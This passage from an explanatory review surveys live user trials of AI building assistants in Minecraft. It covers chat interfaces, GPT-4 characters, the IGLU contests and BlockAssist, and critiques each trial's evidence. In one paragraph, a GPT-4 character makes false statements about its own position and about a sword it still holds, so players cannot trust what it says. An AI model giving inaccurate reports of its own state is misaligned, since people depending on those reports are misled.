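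The comments also suggest a test for simulation, in which the assistant builds a wall one block too high, the simulated builder breaks one of the extra blocks, and researchers count how many of the others the assistant removes. This would be a more direct test of the behaviour participants praised than the total number of actions is. People would still have to say how much that behaviour matters to them, because a block count doesn't distinguish a frustrating correction from a trivial one.

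Both the simulation and the trial used a fixed plan, so any block outside it counted as a mistake. Participants had no reason to care about the house beyond finishing it, but somebody designing their own house might like an unexpected window. AssistanceZero could therefore be more useful than the trial suggests. The trial also couldn't test how well AssistanceZero performs when people change their minds, because none of the sixteen participants had a reason to.

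## What have other live trials with Minecraft builders found?

Participants in the sixteen-person study could communicate with the assistant only by placing and breaking blocks. In several other live trials, people could tell the agent what they wanted. They often liked this, but there is little evidence that it helped them build faster or better.

### Chat or typed commands

*Talking-to-Build* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two interfaces for Minecraft. In one, people typed commands with coordinates. In the other, they wrote requests in ordinary language, which GPT-4-turbo turned into game commands. Thirty people did six tasks with each interface. Three were simple, such as placing a torch or changing the weather, and three were complex, such as building a small structure. The researchers balanced the order of the conditions.

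A single typed command could also build a castle, a pyramid or a house of a chosen size and material, so neither interface required people to place blocks by hand.

After each task, participants rated their experience of the game and how usable the interface was, on scales from 0 to 4:

| Average rating | Commands | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Experience, simple tasks | 3.07 | 3.52 |
| Experience, complex tasks | 2.93 | 3.20 |
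| Usability, simple tasks | 2.58 | 3.12 |
| Usability, complex tasks | 2.47 | 2.58 |

Chat gave people a significantly better experience overall (p = .009). Its overall usability advantage was not significant (p = .082), but a second analysis in the same paper gives p = .040, so this result is borderline. Nearly all of the advantage came from the simple tasks.

Participants also ranked the four combinations of interface and task. They liked chat with complex tasks best, although they had found chat much less usable for complex tasks than for simple ones. Perhaps getting a furnished house from one sentence is more exciting than changing the weather, even if the house takes several attempts.

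Sun and colleagues also conclude that chat significantly improved performance, but their evidence, which comes from logs, is weak. People using chat issued more commands per session (12.3 compared with 8.7) and spent longer on each session (913 seconds compared with 755). The researchers interpret this as engagement, but it could also reflect failed attempts, since participants often had to retry their requests. The paper gives no count of completed tasks and no score for the buildings.

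Some of the requests would be hard to score anyway. One player asked for a "puppy robot", which doesn't exist in Minecraft, and the model produced a tame wolf with that name, but only the player could say whether that was a success.

### Characters that could talk but not build

In *Collaborative Quest Completion with LLM-driven Non-Player Characters in Minecraft*, Rao, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied 28 people who played for half an hour with two characters running on GPT-4. Players could type or speak to them. The first character, Elena, asked the player to build a path up to a floating island and rescue her friend Alaric, who then asked for help finding his sword.

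All 28 players spoke to Elena, 24 collected materials, 18 built the path, 13 found Alaric and 7 finished the quest. Collecting the materials and building the path took even skilled players about ten minutes. Elena could mine stone, dirt and wood and hand them over, but the researchers gave her no function for placing blocks. Some players asked the characters to do things they couldn't, such as build a bridge. Rao and colleagues report that some players gave up on the path after Elena helped less than they had hoped.

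Talking also let players make up for what the characters couldn't see. When Alaric was stuck in a pit, he asked for blocks to step on, and the player placed them. Other players warned the characters about approaching monsters.

However, a character that talks can mislead people. Alaric told one player that he was right beside them when he wasn't, and told another that he had dropped a sword he was still holding. Players can see the mistakes of an assistant that only places blocks, but they may have to check whether a spoken claim is true.

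Even so, 88% said in the survey that they had fun and 65% said they would play again, although only 44% rated the overall experience above average. (No whole number of players out of 28 gives 88%, so some probably skipped the question.) The participants were company employees who had volunteered to play during working hours, which may have put them in a good mood. No group played without the characters, so the trial can't show whether the characters helped anyone finish.

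### Instructions and block-matching in the IGLU contests

In the IGLU (Interactive Grounded Language Understanding) contests of 2021 and 2022, a person called the architect could see a target structure made of coloured blocks and told a builder how to make it. As in MBAG, the builder couldn't see the target.

The 2021 contest used recordings instead of live play. In *Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment*, Kiseleva, Li and colleagues (2022) had three judges read instructions and watch pairs of videos showing how the two best agents responded. The judges gave the contest winner 88% of their votes. The winner also had the higher automatic score for how closely the finished blocks matched the target, 0.365 to 0.34.

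Kiseleva and colleagues say this confirms the automatic result, but with only two agents, the votes and the score would agree half the time by chance. The winning agent also showed little understanding. It mostly acted at random, but usually chose blocks in colours mentioned in the conversation. The judges may have preferred it just because the colours were right, which would explain why its lead was tiny in the score but large in the votes.

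*IGLU 2022* (2022), the organisers' proposal for the next contest, planned a final evaluation in which people would interact with the agents. *IDAT* (Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports on the live trial. Workers from Mechanical Turk joined a Minecraft server as architects. They typed an instruction, ended their turn and watched the agent act, then repeated this until the structure was finished or they gave up. Each worker played two games with the same target but different agents, without knowing which agents these were, and then chose the better agent.

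The automatic score in 2022 was an F1 score for blocks. Suppose the target requires ten changes, and the agent makes eight, of which four are correct. Half of the agent's changes are correct, and it has made 40% of the required ones, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 + 0.4) = 0.44. None of the agents in the live trial averaged anywhere near that:

| Agent | F1 | Comparisons won | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|
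| Brain Agent, first in the contest | 0.254 | 17 of 30 | 57% |
| MHB-Pegasus, second in the contest | 0.178 | 13 of 32 | 41% |
| MHB, the organisers' baseline | 0.150 | 15 of 28 | 54% |

Mohanty and colleagues see some alignment between these preferences and F1. Brain Agent ranked first on both, but people preferred the baseline to MHB-Pegasus by nine games to six, the reverse of the F1 order. With so few games, neither the agreement nor the disagreement means much. If people had no real preference, a split of 9–6 or wider would happen about 61% of the time, and Brain Agent's 10–7 result against MHB-Pegasus is no more convincing.

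Mohanty and colleagues say none of the agents completed the tasks, but the workers, unlike BASALT's judges, couldn't call a draw. The researchers recommend adding a neutral option in future.

The workers' comments are more informative than their votes. They complained about agents that ended their turns without doing anything, ignored the requested colour or built in the wrong place. The scoring program compared the agent's blocks with the target at the position where they overlapped best, so the right shape in the wrong place could still get a high F1 score, even though someone who had asked for three red blocks on a particular side would see it as a mistake.

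The agents struggled particularly with corrections. One worker asked Brain Agent for three blue blocks and got them, but facing the wrong way. When the worker asked it to fix this, it started placing and breaking blocks at random. All three agents tended to behave sensibly for the first few turns at most. These agents are several years old, so the trial is a poor guide to how well current models handle corrections.

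Even a perfect builder would sometimes have needed to ask a question. The organisers collected 8,136 written instructions for short building tasks and had other people try to follow them. Those people marked 13% as unclear, and usually asked about colour, direction, the number of blocks or which blocks to change. When three people reassessed 100 of the instructions, their agreement about which ones were unclear was only "fair", so an agent that asks about everything one person might find ambiguous would annoy others. The contest separately tested how programs handle unclear instructions, by having them decide when a question was needed and rank questions that people had already written.

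Most later work on similar tasks has not used live partners. In *BAP v2* (2025), programs predict what human builders did next in recorded games between two people. In those recordings, architects often talk while the builder is still placing blocks, which IGLU's turn system prevented. In 2026, Lee and colleagues included a task in which a client asks for a three-room house and then wants four rooms, but the client exists only in the written instructions.

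### Do people prefer the help that works best?

In the sixteen-person study, people gave higher ratings to the AI assistant that saved them work. But Sun and colleagues' participants enjoyed chat more even though their sessions took longer, and most of Rao and colleagues' players had fun without finishing the quest.

An older experiment measured both speed and satisfaction, but with the roles reversed. Köhn, Wichlacz and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Instructions at Different Levels of Abstraction*, had a program give instructions to people who were building a house or a bridge. It used one of three strategies:

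- describe every block
- name whole parts, such as a railing
- explain how to build a part the first time, then refer to it by name

For the bridge, people who learned each part first finished faster than those who got only the names of parts, and were more satisfied than those who got every block described. Measuring only time would have missed the difference in satisfaction. For the walls of the house, people were fastest when given the names of whole parts, presumably because everyone already knows what a wall is.

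More information can also slow people down. In the main experiment of *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022), people built an 89-piece house as quickly as possible with a helper that gathered materials but could not place blocks. Players couldn't talk to the helper. Some saw a short description of what it was doing, and others saw a diagram of the rules it used to decide what to do.

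Beginners did better with explanations, although the more detailed ones could overload them. Experts did worse with explanations. The researchers think reading them hurt the experts' performance more than understanding the helper improved it.

In a separate experiment, 48 people watched the game and answered questions about it every two minutes. Explanations helped them understand and predict the helper, but made no significant difference to how well they followed what was currently happening. Understanding an assistant better therefore doesn't guarantee building faster with it. Hearing an assistant like AssistanceZero announce its guesses about the house might help a beginner but distract an expert.

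None of these results shows whether the people who got the most help were also the most satisfied. Rao and colleagues could test this by comparing the survey answers of the seven players who finished with those of the other 21, although with so few people, only a large difference would be convincing.

### New testbeds and BlockAssist

Two recent papers offer tools for running more trials. One of them, *Building an LLM-Based Teammate in Minecraft* (2025), from the annual meeting of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, presents a testbed for human-AI collaboration. Its online summary gives no outcome data.

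*Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser version of Minecraft in which a person and an AI helper have fifteen minutes to build a house. Afterwards, the person can replay both players' views side by side and ask GPT-4 about the helper's decisions. For example, someone who noticed the helper still chopping wood when there was already plenty could ask which stage of its plan it had been in.

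The researchers propose a study in which people build three times, with or without this review between rounds. They might also introduce random errors into what the helper perceives, decides or does, and see whether people can identify the cause. The study would be a good test of whether talking about mistakes improves the next session, but the paper reports no results from it.

In 2025, the company Gensyn released BlockAssist, which let the public use an assistant based on AssistanceZero. The assistant started with only basic knowledge of the game's commands, according to Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist*. According to Gensyn's documentation, *BlockAssist (Paused)*, players ran the software on their own computers and had a structure to build. The assistant observed what they did, where they placed blocks and how they solved the task.

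After each session, the software used the recording to train a new version of the assistant on the player's computer. Players then uploaded the new version to Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and Gensyn's network recorded the submission. A public leaderboard tracked progress. Gensyn has since stopped maintaining BlockAssist.

Gensyn told players that every block they placed would make the assistant smarter, but neither page gives evidence of this. Neither reports a comparison with building alone, ratings, or measurements of an assistant before and after training. A few sessions may not achieve much, because AssistanceZero needed millions of practice steps and a person taking five actions a second would produce only 18,000 in an hour.

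A simple experiment could settle the question by having each player build several unfamiliar houses, some with a new assistant and some with the one trained on their own sessions, without knowing which was which. Randomizing the order would keep the player's practice from being mistaken for improvement in the assistant.
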